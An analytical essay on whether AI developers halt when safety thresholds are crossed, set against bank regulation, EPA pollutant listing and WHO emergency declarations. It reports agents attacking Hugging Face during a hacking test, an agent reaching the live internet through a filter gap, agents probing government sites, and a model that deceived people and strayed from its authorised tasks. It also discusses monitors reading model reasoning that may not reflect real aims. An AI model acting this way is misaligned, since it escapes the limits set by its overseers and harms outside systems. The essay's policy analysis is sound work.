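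METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. Even with full access, researchers at both organisations found several plausible interpretations for much of the evidence and were very uncertain how to combine it. Giving the judgement to people who would not lose anything from a halt removes one source of bias, but it can still be unclear whether a threshold was crossed.

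By August, crossing this threshold would have led mainly to public goals and conditional promises to delay. Anthropic still told the public that it was below the threshold while privately conceding that it might be above it, so the prospect of a halt cannot fully explain the difference. Collman and colleagues had predicted that companies would keep understating risk because honest figures would worry investors and politicians, and the August wording fits that prediction. Anthropic could also simply have reported its central estimate and left out the uncertainty.

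Anthropic's next step fits Karnofsky's view better. In early November, as Cotra reports, it said in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic probably would not have said this so readily under the old policy, when meeting the threshold would probably have forced it to pause or nearly pause. But a company that sells shares also faces legal claims if it leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus. A mistaken "no" could therefore be expensive too, and in the example that change alone would make Tom say "yes" sooner.

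### Whether precaution would survive a costlier consequence

Companies address this problem by acting before they are sure that a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out the need for them, and OpenAI has applied its "High" safeguards on the same grounds. If doubt is treated as a crossing, an assessor has less opportunity to find reasons to conclude that the threshold was not crossed.

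Treating a model as having crossed a threshold unless the chance is low works well when a "yes" has mild consequences. Suppose Ruth's and Tom's companies both treat a model as having crossed unless the chance is below 5 per cent, and the chance for a new model is 10 per cent. If we count only the losses from being wrong, ignoring that chance has an expected loss of 2 for either company (a tenth of 20). Acting on it has an expected loss of 4.5 for Ruth's company and 90 for Tom's. Ruth's company might accept the small extra loss for the sake of a clear rule. Tom's would lose 88 more, on average, every time the rule applied, and would soon look for a way to avoid applying it.

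Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 resembles Ruth's case. Anthropic says it could put those safeguards in place alone, with a reasonable burden on its operations. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the danger of misaligned models as practice for duties the policy might impose later. It found the risk very low but not completely negligible, and there was no threshold to declare crossed.

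The decision about Opus 4.6 shows precaution starting to weaken. Anthropic's policy still said that doubt should count as a "yes", but the company ruled out a crossing based on a survey that left a great deal of doubt. Its sabotage report covered much of what a crossing would have required, so the company was apparently more willing to accept the consequence than to say that the model might have crossed the threshold.

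At ASL-4, precaution would have meant halting on suspicion. Karnofsky expects a long period in which Anthropic cannot show that risk is low and nobody can show convincingly that it is high. Under a precautionary rule, the company would have to stay halted for that whole period, or until it could build safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build. Anthropic considered defining the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Instead, it rewrote the policy before its models reached those levels. That was more open than bending a judgement about a particular model, but it means that Anthropic kept to precaution only while it could do so without a long halt.

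Even when precautions are easy to take, some of the pressure shifts to judging whether the safeguards work. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Nothing suggests that anyone deliberately ignored the gap, but the company had been relying on those safeguards to make it less urgent to establish definitively what the model could do.

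OpenAI is the clearest example of a company acknowledging that a threshold was crossed even though the consequence was a halt. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August 2026, after internal tests showed significant progress in programming and cybersecurity. The report's headline stated that the model had crossed the "critical" threshold. OpenAI's policy attaches a halt to that threshold, so the company had a strong incentive to find the evidence inconclusive. The admission may have been easier because OpenAI paused only parts of the work, a much smaller loss than giving up a model.

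## Whether developers halt when their own rules or incidents call for it

In 2023, Anthropic made the best-known promise to halt. The company withdrew it in February 2026, before having to choose between halting and breaking the promise. OpenAI stopped work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026, but only once because of a capability threshold in its published policy.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

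Anthropic's promise to pause included the exception described earlier, in a footnote. From the policy's second version onward, the exception applied if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate the danger. Williams and Freund point out that the exception made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle. Several companies were training models of similar ability, so the condition would probably have been easy to meet.

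The original plan also relied on governments. Anthropic expected that no single company could build some of the later safeguards, and hoped that by the time it needed them the world would have seen the danger and begun to coordinate. When Anthropic explained version 3.0, it said that American policy had instead turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also cited RAND, a research organisation, which found that nobody can currently protect a model's weights against the most capable state attackers, and that doing so will probably require help from national security agencies. A company that kept its promise might therefore have waited years for protections it could not build.

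Competition was the main reason for the change. The argument was that the total danger from AI depends on what every developer does, so if Anthropic stopped while others continued, less careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. This is a serious argument, but it depends on Anthropic being more careful than the companies that would overtake it, and on its research reducing the danger more than its models increase it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing both. Any of its rivals could make the same argument, and if they all did, no developer would ever stop.

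Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but reply that if only regulation can solve it, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it has. They also think a pause would have credibly signaled that the company considered the danger serious, and might have pushed others to act. Karnofsky expected a lone pause to look alarmist and achieve little. The two sides disagree about how governments and rivals would react, and there was hardly any evidence on that when Anthropic changed its policy.

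### Keeping the promise, using the exception or dropping it

Williams and Freund compare three options that Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it an incentive to claim that its models added little risk. The third option, which Anthropic took, was to drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about the risks. Williams and Freund prefer this option because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than leave in place a commitment it will not follow.

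Williams and Freund's preference depends partly on their forecast that Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Someone who had given the pause a one-in-three chance would see a much larger loss. Even a doubtful promise to pause had some value, because breaking it would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. Williams and Freund concede that a company that admits to unacceptable risk in a report while defending a release will not provoke the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

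As a fourth option, Anthropic could have promised to pause for a fixed period, perhaps three months, and then publish its reasons for continuing or not. This would have given staff time to work on safeguards and outsiders time to respond, without committing the company to wait for safeguards it might never be able to build. Anthropic has since accepted similar short delays, including a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones.

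Critics say that Anthropic broke its word. Anthropic had always said that it would revise the policy, so changing it was not itself a breach. The stronger complaint is that many people believed the pause was binding and the company did not correct them. Karnofsky acknowledges that removing the commitment was the biggest change in version 3.0, but calls the old commitment "implied". That seems too weak for the security rules at least, since Anthropic said plainly in version 2.2 that it would pause training until the required standard was in place. The exception supports Karnofsky's description, though few people would check a footnote to see whether the pause was binding.

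The new policy is not clear about stopping either. Williams and Freund could not tell whether Anthropic would pause if it broke its remaining unconditional commitments, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections.

### OpenAI's stops in 2026

OpenAI has stopped more often than Anthropic, though it never made a pause as central to its public image. Its main stops in 2026 differed in what triggered them and how much work they interrupted.

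| Trigger | What stopped | How long | Published capability threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July | Some reinforcement learning on the newest models | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | No |
| Tests in August could not rule out that Astra was "Critical" in cybersecurity | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Until each task met the rules | Yes |
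| An agent in training reached the public internet on 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Until 1 October | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra did poorly in alignment tests | Its planned October release | OpenAI released a later model in November | No |

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, while taking a test of hacking skills. OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then decided task by task what could safely resume. It also paused some reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results on tasks it attempts.

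OpenAI announced that pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which mentioned both the attack and the early results for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later dated the pause to the two weeks after the attack, so the attack seems to have triggered it. Training resumed on a smaller scale once OpenAI had isolated its systems better and expanded its monitoring. The largest run had to wait for stricter safety and security requirements.

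### The one stop that involved a threshold

Astra was the clearest test of a written halt rule. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must halt further development of a "Critical" model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said that after a few days of testing it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. It had reached that conclusion only the night before. OpenAI was therefore willing to report an ambiguous result quickly, even though reaching the threshold would require a halt.

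OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new security controls, which included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger encryption of the weights. Eleven days later, some training and testing of Astra met the new standard, but a significant amount of other work was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development as its framework required, although the framework uses the word "halt".

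The partial pause could be consistent with the rule in two ways. OpenAI may not yet have concluded that Astra was "Critical", and when a model only seems likely to cross a threshold, the framework requires the company to start work on safeguards. Alternatively, OpenAI may have counted the new controls as specified safeguards, which would have immediately lifted the requirement to halt. None of OpenAI's posts about Astra mentions the "Critical standard" that the framework requires safeguards to meet, so outsiders cannot tell which reading the company used.

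On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was "Critical". By then the model had scored 100 per cent on a test of exploiting known software flaws, and had found new flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into helping with prohibited hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and further filters and monitors backed up those refusals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

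The first model to cross a threshold with a halt attached went on sale within a month, and work on it never stopped completely. This may have been reasonable, since the framework is meant to make dangerous models safe to use and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened the protections. But OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and decided when it had complied. In 2025 it had also said it expected to update the framework before any model became "Critical", and on 18 August it was still planning that update.

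If the potential losses from a halt put pressure on OpenAI, the company seems to have responded mainly by interpreting "halt" narrowly, so it did not need to deny what the model could do. This is better than hiding the capability, because outsiders learned about the danger and could object. But it also means a developer can weaken a strict consequence without changing the policy's text.

### Stops that no threshold required

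The September pause was the broadest. It began with an exercise in which an agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent's search tool returned irrelevant results, so it tried to query other search engines directly and failed. It then reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a system can look up.

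OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would catch any attempt that succeeded. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later, according to *Beijing Business Today*. But the restriction on internet access had failed, so OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools.

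Before resuming, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then attack its own systems to find others. It never resumed the run where the incident happened, even though the training had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. The company decided on the wider stop some time after the incident, so it may have lasted less than eleven days. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

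OpenAI considered this incident less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, yet it stopped more work. The company may have become more cautious, or the earlier experience may have made stopping easier. Public pressure could also have mattered. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer.

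OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from the public, but this was not a halt in the strict sense because the company could continue developing the model's successors. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived people more and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

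GPT-6.1 Astra failed standards for its behaviour, not its capabilities. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra even though it had "Critical" hacking ability, because OpenAI judged that model to be well behaved and well guarded. Capabilities alone would therefore not explain why OpenAI held back the newer model.

A smaller stop at OpenAI earlier in the year followed the same pattern. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how staff trying out a model built for long tasks ran into failures that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused their access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

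The trigger for these stops is often easier to recognise than a crossed threshold. Whether an agent reached the internet is a plain fact, whereas experts can argue for months about whether a model gives "meaningful" help. A company can't write a definition in advance that excludes such an incident, though it could miss one through poor monitoring. The weakness is that the company acts only after something has gone wrong. That is tolerable when the failure is a visit to a chatbot, but the first incident that reveals a more capable model's intentions could be much worse.

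In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A company that followed this strictly would stop work whenever the argument for safety failed, without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. However, OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and a company that writes and approves its own arguments may be too easily convinced by them.

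### When stopping is cheap

OpenAI also halts individual training runs on very weak evidence. If its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI treats doubt as a reason to stop, as Anthropic's old rule about safeguards did, and can accept this because losing a few hours does little harm.

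This is good evidence that a small halt does not need an extreme threshold. It also depends on the monitors, which partly read the model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes research showing that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real aims. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI replied that the company knew this and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

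The invented figures used earlier show how much the length of a halt matters. Suppose a catastrophe causes a loss of 1000, and the developer loses 4 for every two weeks it stops. A two-week pause lets it fix a problem responsible for half the expected harm. A two-year stop prevents all the harm, but the developer loses 208.

| | Developer bears all the harm | Developer bears a fifth of the harm |
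|---|---|---|
| Pauses for two weeks when the probability of harm exceeds | 0.8% | 4% |
| Stops for two years when the probability of harm exceeds | 20.8% | Never |

Each row compares stopping only with carrying on. A developer that counts everyone's losses would pause for two weeks at less than one-twentieth of the probability it would need to stop for two years. The developer that bears a fifth of the harm would still pause for two weeks at a probability of 4 per cent, but would not stop for two years at any probability. The figures probably make the long stop look better than it is, because the developer is likely to lose more with each fortnight as rivals catch up and then move ahead.

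Short stops therefore weaken part of the argument for extreme thresholds. Meta argued for a high bar on the assumption that halting is a last resort, but a company that can pause one kind of work for ten days could set a low threshold for a brief stop and a much higher one for an indefinite stop. The framework under which OpenAI released Astra is a step toward this approach, since it calls for the company's safety advisers to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

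A short pause works only if the company can fix the problem before the pause ends. OpenAI knew what had failed in September and how to repair it. But nobody knows how to repair a model that reliably hides its aims, or how one company could protect its weights against the best state-backed thieves. If a pause ends without a solution, the company must extend it or go ahead anyway, a choice Anthropic avoided by dropping its promise.

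### What would change over several years

OpenAI's customers barely noticed the September pause. Beijing Business Today reported that ChatGPT and the service for outside developers ran as usual, so the company kept most of its income. Unlike an eleven-day pause, a stop lasting years would lead customers to move to rivals with better models, investors to want their money back, and researchers to leave for companies where they could train models.

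OpenAI complained about even the short stops, saying in August that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". By the end of November it was calling for shared rules requiring every developer to show that its safeguards worked before going past agreed limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company described its pause as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a developer holding back alone can fall behind. Anthropic had made nearly the same argument in February for not pausing at all. OpenAI's version is somewhat more persuasive because it came after a pause, although both companies would benefit if their rivals had to slow down too.

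The reactions also give some evidence about whether one company's pause leads others to act. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in August, saying its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. In September, Condon quoted President Trump as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But by then the heads of both companies were calling for slower development across the industry, and Trump had just agreed with China's president to share information about AI dangers. The incidents may have contributed more to these developments than the pauses did. A longer pause might have sent a stronger signal, or rivals might have treated it as an opportunity, as Karnofsky feared.

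OpenAI has said it expects to "hit pause" again as new problems appear. A series of short pauses could add up to a long one if repairs kept failing, and each extension would be only slightly more burdensome than the last. But the company's framework sets no number of failed repairs that should trigger a longer pause, and OpenAI would decide for itself each time whether the latest repair was good enough.

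## All-or-nothing triggers in air pollution, banking and disease control

Only a few AI companies have had to act on their thresholds, and only for about three years. Air pollution, banking and disease control have much longer records. In each field, people attached a drastic response to a trigger, and reformers later tried to add intermediate steps. A public body with no product to lose decided when to act, so these cases can show whether a drastic consequence delays even decision-makers with much less money at stake, though not how a company would judge itself.

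### Listing a hazardous air pollutant

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list as hazardous any air pollutant whose emissions "may reasonably be anticipated" to increase deaths or serious illness. The EPA did not need proof of harm to list a substance, but once it did, it had to set a standard that protected public health "with an ample margin of safety", apparently whatever the cost. Many carcinogens have no known safe dose, so the Act, read literally, could require zero emissions and force whole industries to close.

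The EPA listed few substances. By 1981 it had regulated asbestos, beryllium, mercury and vinyl chloride and had listed three more, according to Mendeloff's *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981). It was studying another 36, none of them close to being regulated, and had never considered hundreds of others. By 1990 it had listed a total of eight substances.

The EPA took almost three years to set a standard for vinyl chloride after the discovery that the gas caused cancer in people. Mendeloff cites David Doniger's explanation that the agency did not want to flout the law or shut down the industries involved.

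Mendeloff argues more generally that stricter standards lead to fewer of them. An agency needs more evidence to defend a strict rule in court, and industry is more likely to sue over it. He compares an agency that issues one standard a year, cutting exposure by 95 per cent, with one that issues five, each cutting it by 50 per cent. If the substances are equally harmful and harm is proportional to exposure, the second agency prevents more than two and a half times as much harm. It probably also spends less per death prevented, because the last reductions in exposure tend to be the most expensive. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the same pattern in *Paradoxes of the Regulatory State* (1990), where officials who can't soften a draconian rule apply it to fewer substances.

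Some environmentalists seem to have agreed that strictness was holding up the list. *The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation*, written about 16 years after the Act, describes how they fought for a much longer list and offered to accept standards based on the best available technology in return. They had no reason to want these weaker standards for their own sake.

Congress had written the threshold and set it low, so the EPA could not control its wording, one of the three points of pressure described earlier. The delay came when the agency had to declare that a substance met the threshold.

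Congress rewrote the programme in 1990. It listed 189 pollutants itself and split the consequence into two stages. The EPA would first set standards based on what the cleanest plants of each type already achieved, an approach much less likely to close an industry. Years later it would assess the remaining risk and tighten a standard if people still lacked an ample margin of safety. The Frontier Model Forum's two thresholds for AI have a similar structure.

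The jump from eight pollutants to 189 is weaker support for the argument about halts than it looks, because Congress took the listing decision away from the EPA when it softened the consequence. Nobody can tell how many substances the agency would have listed if only the consequence had changed.

Some evidence also suggests that severity was only part of the problem. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that "safe" did not mean free of risk and that the EPA could consider costs when it chose the margin of safety. The agency still added nothing to the list in the next three years, though Congress was by then debating a new law. Under a different law, the EPA could order manufacturers to test chemicals, a far milder consequence than closing a plant. Yet Mendeloff reports that by 1981 it had dealt with only three of the 42 items on its priority list for testing. He also blames a shortage of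 good staff and uncertainty about health effects, and concedes that the empirical case for his theory is much weaker than the conceptual one.

The EPA remained reluctant to regulate even after the consequence became milder. *The Myth of EPA Overregulation* (2012) argues that the agency continued to underregulate hazardous pollutants after 1990, for example when large plants were starting up, shutting down or malfunctioning.

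The comparison with AI is weakest on who decides. The EPA owned no plants, so its reluctance must have come from other pressures, such as lawsuits, the threat to jobs and political opposition. An AI company would face many of the same pressures and would also lose its own revenue. But the case is also a warning to people who want an outside body to decide when AI development stops, because a regulator may hesitate to use a power it considers too drastic.

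The 1990 solution may not work as well for AI because it relied on some plants already being clean enough for others to copy. A rule based on the best current practice in AI could still be weak.

### Closing a failing bank

A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes, and this capital absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. In the 1980s, American regulators were often slow to close institutions that had run out of capital.

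The worst delays involved savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent mostly for mortgages. High interest rates were ruining them. Their regulator lowered the minimum capital requirement from 5 per cent of insured accounts to 4 per cent in 1980 and 3 per cent in 1982, and relaxed its accounting rules so that the associations looked healthier. At the end of 1982, 415 were insolvent. According to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, part of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's history of the period, closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, roughly four times what their insurance fund held. The eventual cost was about $160 billion.

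This regulator moved its threshold when it could not afford the consequence, as critics expect AI companies to do. It also had too few examiners, and many officials believed the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell.

The agency that had licensed an ordinary bank usually decided when to close it, while the insurance fund paid for any delay. *Bank Examination and Enforcement*, another chapter of the FDIC's history, suggests that the licensing agency might worry about the local economy or feel some loyalty to the bank. Before December 1989, the federal agency for national banks would close a bank only after the bank had exhausted both its capital and its reserves against bad loans. State authorities could generally act earlier, for instance when a bank was in an unsafe condition. In the six states with the most failures, the federal agency closed 38 per cent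 of its failed banks later than the 1991 rules would have allowed, compared with 17 per cent for the state authorities. Closure was equally drastic in both cases, so its severity can't explain the difference.

Congress responded in 1991 with "prompt corrective action", a set of steps that regulators must take as a bank's capital falls.

| Category | Main capital measure | What follows |
|---|---|---|
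| Well capitalised | 10% or more of risk-weighted assets | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | Limits on deposits obtained through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | A plan to restore capital, and limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Stricter limits, which can include replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Closure, generally within 90 days |

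Risk-weighted assets count risky loans more heavily than safe ones. Banks must also meet other capital ratios, and regulators can postpone a closure if they document why waiting would cost the insurance fund less.

The steps changed less than they seem to have, because regulators already had milder measures, such as legal orders to stop unsafe practices. *Bank Examination and Enforcement* looks at 127 failed FDIC-supervised banks that the new rules would have closed earlier. The FDIC had already taken formal action against 101 of them, on average 419 days before the rules would have required closure. The law mainly made action compulsory, including by setting a deadline for the last step.

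The same chapter estimates that between 1980 and 1992 that deadline would have closed 343 failed banks sooner, but saved only about 2 per cent of the cost of all bank failures in the period. It might also have closed 143 banks that survived, although many would probably have raised new capital instead. The saving is small partly because many of the losses were already hidden in a bank's loans by the time its capital had run down.

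### How the steps performed in the financial crisis

The new rules had their first serious test after 2007. *Bank Regulation* (2011), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 569 banks that fell into the three lowest categories between 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7 per cent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 per cent for the 25 banks that failed without first falling into those categories. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that the process might have reduced losses by one to three percentage points, but the difference could have been due to chance.

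Many banks lost capital too fast for the steps to help. Of the 270, 40 per cent skipped the "undercapitalised" stage, so the first required action came at a lower level of capital. Regulators said the rules were not designed for such a sudden downturn. A review by the agencies' inspectors general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) concluded that regulators had applied the rules appropriately, but that the reliance on capital limited what the rules could do.

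Capital is a lagging measure because a bank's recorded capital shrinks only after it has made bad loans, borrowers have stopped paying and earnings have fallen. According to GAO's model, a regulator could have seen trouble sooner in the loans themselves. For a typical bank, a one-standard-deviation rise in troubled loans increased the chance of failure over the next year from 2.8 to 7.8 per cent.

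Congress had heard this before it passed the law. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (April 1991) examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet capital standards and found that problems with loans, earnings or management had typically come first. It proposed "tripwires" for those problems, each with a required response. The regulators agreed that they should look beyond capital, but they doubted that anyone could quantify the quality of a bank's management, and they wanted to keep their discretion. The law let them set standards in areas other than capital, but GAO later found that they made little use of this power.

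Supervisors also had earlier warnings of their own. GAO found that 82.5 per cent of 252 banks that failed between 2008 and 2010 had been on internal watch lists, at a median of 631 days before failure. But a listing did not require supervisors to act, and the trigger that did require action came too late. In a group of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half faced no enforcement action until their last 180 days.

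GAO recommended additional triggers again in 2011. Regulators considered them but did not add them, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation*, a preliminary review of the March 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. Both banks had strong capital measures in 2022, although supervisors had identified problems at both as early as 2018. The Federal Reserve started work on an enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in August 2022 and had not finished when the bank collapsed. The two failures may cost the insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion, according to *Bank Supervision* (2024), in which GAO asked Congress to require triggers other than capital. Congress had not acted by February 2026.

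A graded AI policy can fail in the same way if it relies on a measure that gives results late. Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests of the speed of AI research both require a sustained change in pace, and laboratory trials often finish after a newer model has been released. Milder consequences would make it easier to declare such thresholds met, but they would not produce the evidence any sooner.

Acting earlier brings more false alarms. Between 1980 and 1994, examiners gave 4,808 banks one of the two worst ratings, and 73 per cent of those banks recovered or merged without help from the insurer. If closure had been the only response to a bad rating, regulators would have shut nearly three banks that could have survived for each one that failed, and examiners would have had good reason to withhold the rating. Because regulators had milder responses, examiners could give the rating early. This is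 the best support in the banking record for graded safeguards, though some of the banks may have recovered only because supervisors intervened.

Banks differ from AI companies in several ways besides having an outside regulator. They report their capital every quarter under common rules, and enough of them fail for researchers to check whether a trigger works. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to avoid the triggers, which makes them safer. An AI company, by contrast, can avoid a capability threshold only by building a weaker model, which costs it sales, or by testing the model less thoroughly, which doesn't improve safety.

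### Declaring an international health emergency

Under the International Health Regulations, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting a committee of outside experts. For most of the regulations' history, the only options were to declare an emergency or not. The declaration itself does little beyond triggering recommendations that countries may ignore. The severe consequences come from other countries, some of which close their borders or restrict trade even when WHO advises against it.

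WHO received reports of Ebola in West Africa in March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. A panel that reviewed the response in 2015 recommended an intermediate level of alert, so that WHO could call for help before declaring a full emergency. When Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, WHO's expert committee advised against a declaration three times before it supported one in July 2019. It feared that travel and trade restrictions would damage the economy and hinder the response.

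The most direct evidence dates from January 2020, when the committee first met about the new coronavirus and could not agree. According to its statement, several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency because of the "restrictive and binary nature" of the decision. The committee also asked WHO to consider an intermediate level. WHO declared an emergency a week later, on 30 January. The binary rule influenced some members' advice, although others hesitated because there were still few cases outside China.

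Governments then negotiated changes to the regulations. Some proposals included an intermediate alert, but the amendments that countries adopted in June 2024 left it out and added a level at the top instead. A "pandemic emergency" is an international emergency caused by an infectious disease that also meets all of these conditions:

- It has spread widely between and within countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
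- It exceeds the capacity of health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid international action involving the whole of government and society.

The new level came into force for most countries in September 2025. It may make the older declaration easier to use, since that is no longer the highest level of alert, but it changes nothing for an outbreak that falls just short of an international emergency. The phrase "high risk" at least lets WHO act before the worst has happened.

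An intermediate alert might not have helped much in 2020. Many governments did little in the month after the January declaration, so they seem unlikely to have responded to a weaker one. WHO also had a graded scale for influenza, with six phases, but it measured how far the disease had spread and not how severe it was. During the H1N1 pandemic, WHO moved to the top phase in June 2009 because the virus was spreading in more than one region, even though most cases were mild. Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger.

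WHO cannot order anyone to stop anything and, unlike an AI company, does not bear the main cost of its own declaration. Much of that cost falls on the affected country, which WHO relies on heavily for information about the outbreak. A government that expects to lose trade and tourism therefore has a reason to report late. An outside regulator of AI would have a similar problem if it relied on developers for test results that could lead to a halt. An outbreak eventually shows up in hospitals whatever the government reports, but a dangerous ability in an unreleased model may stay hidden until someone uses it.
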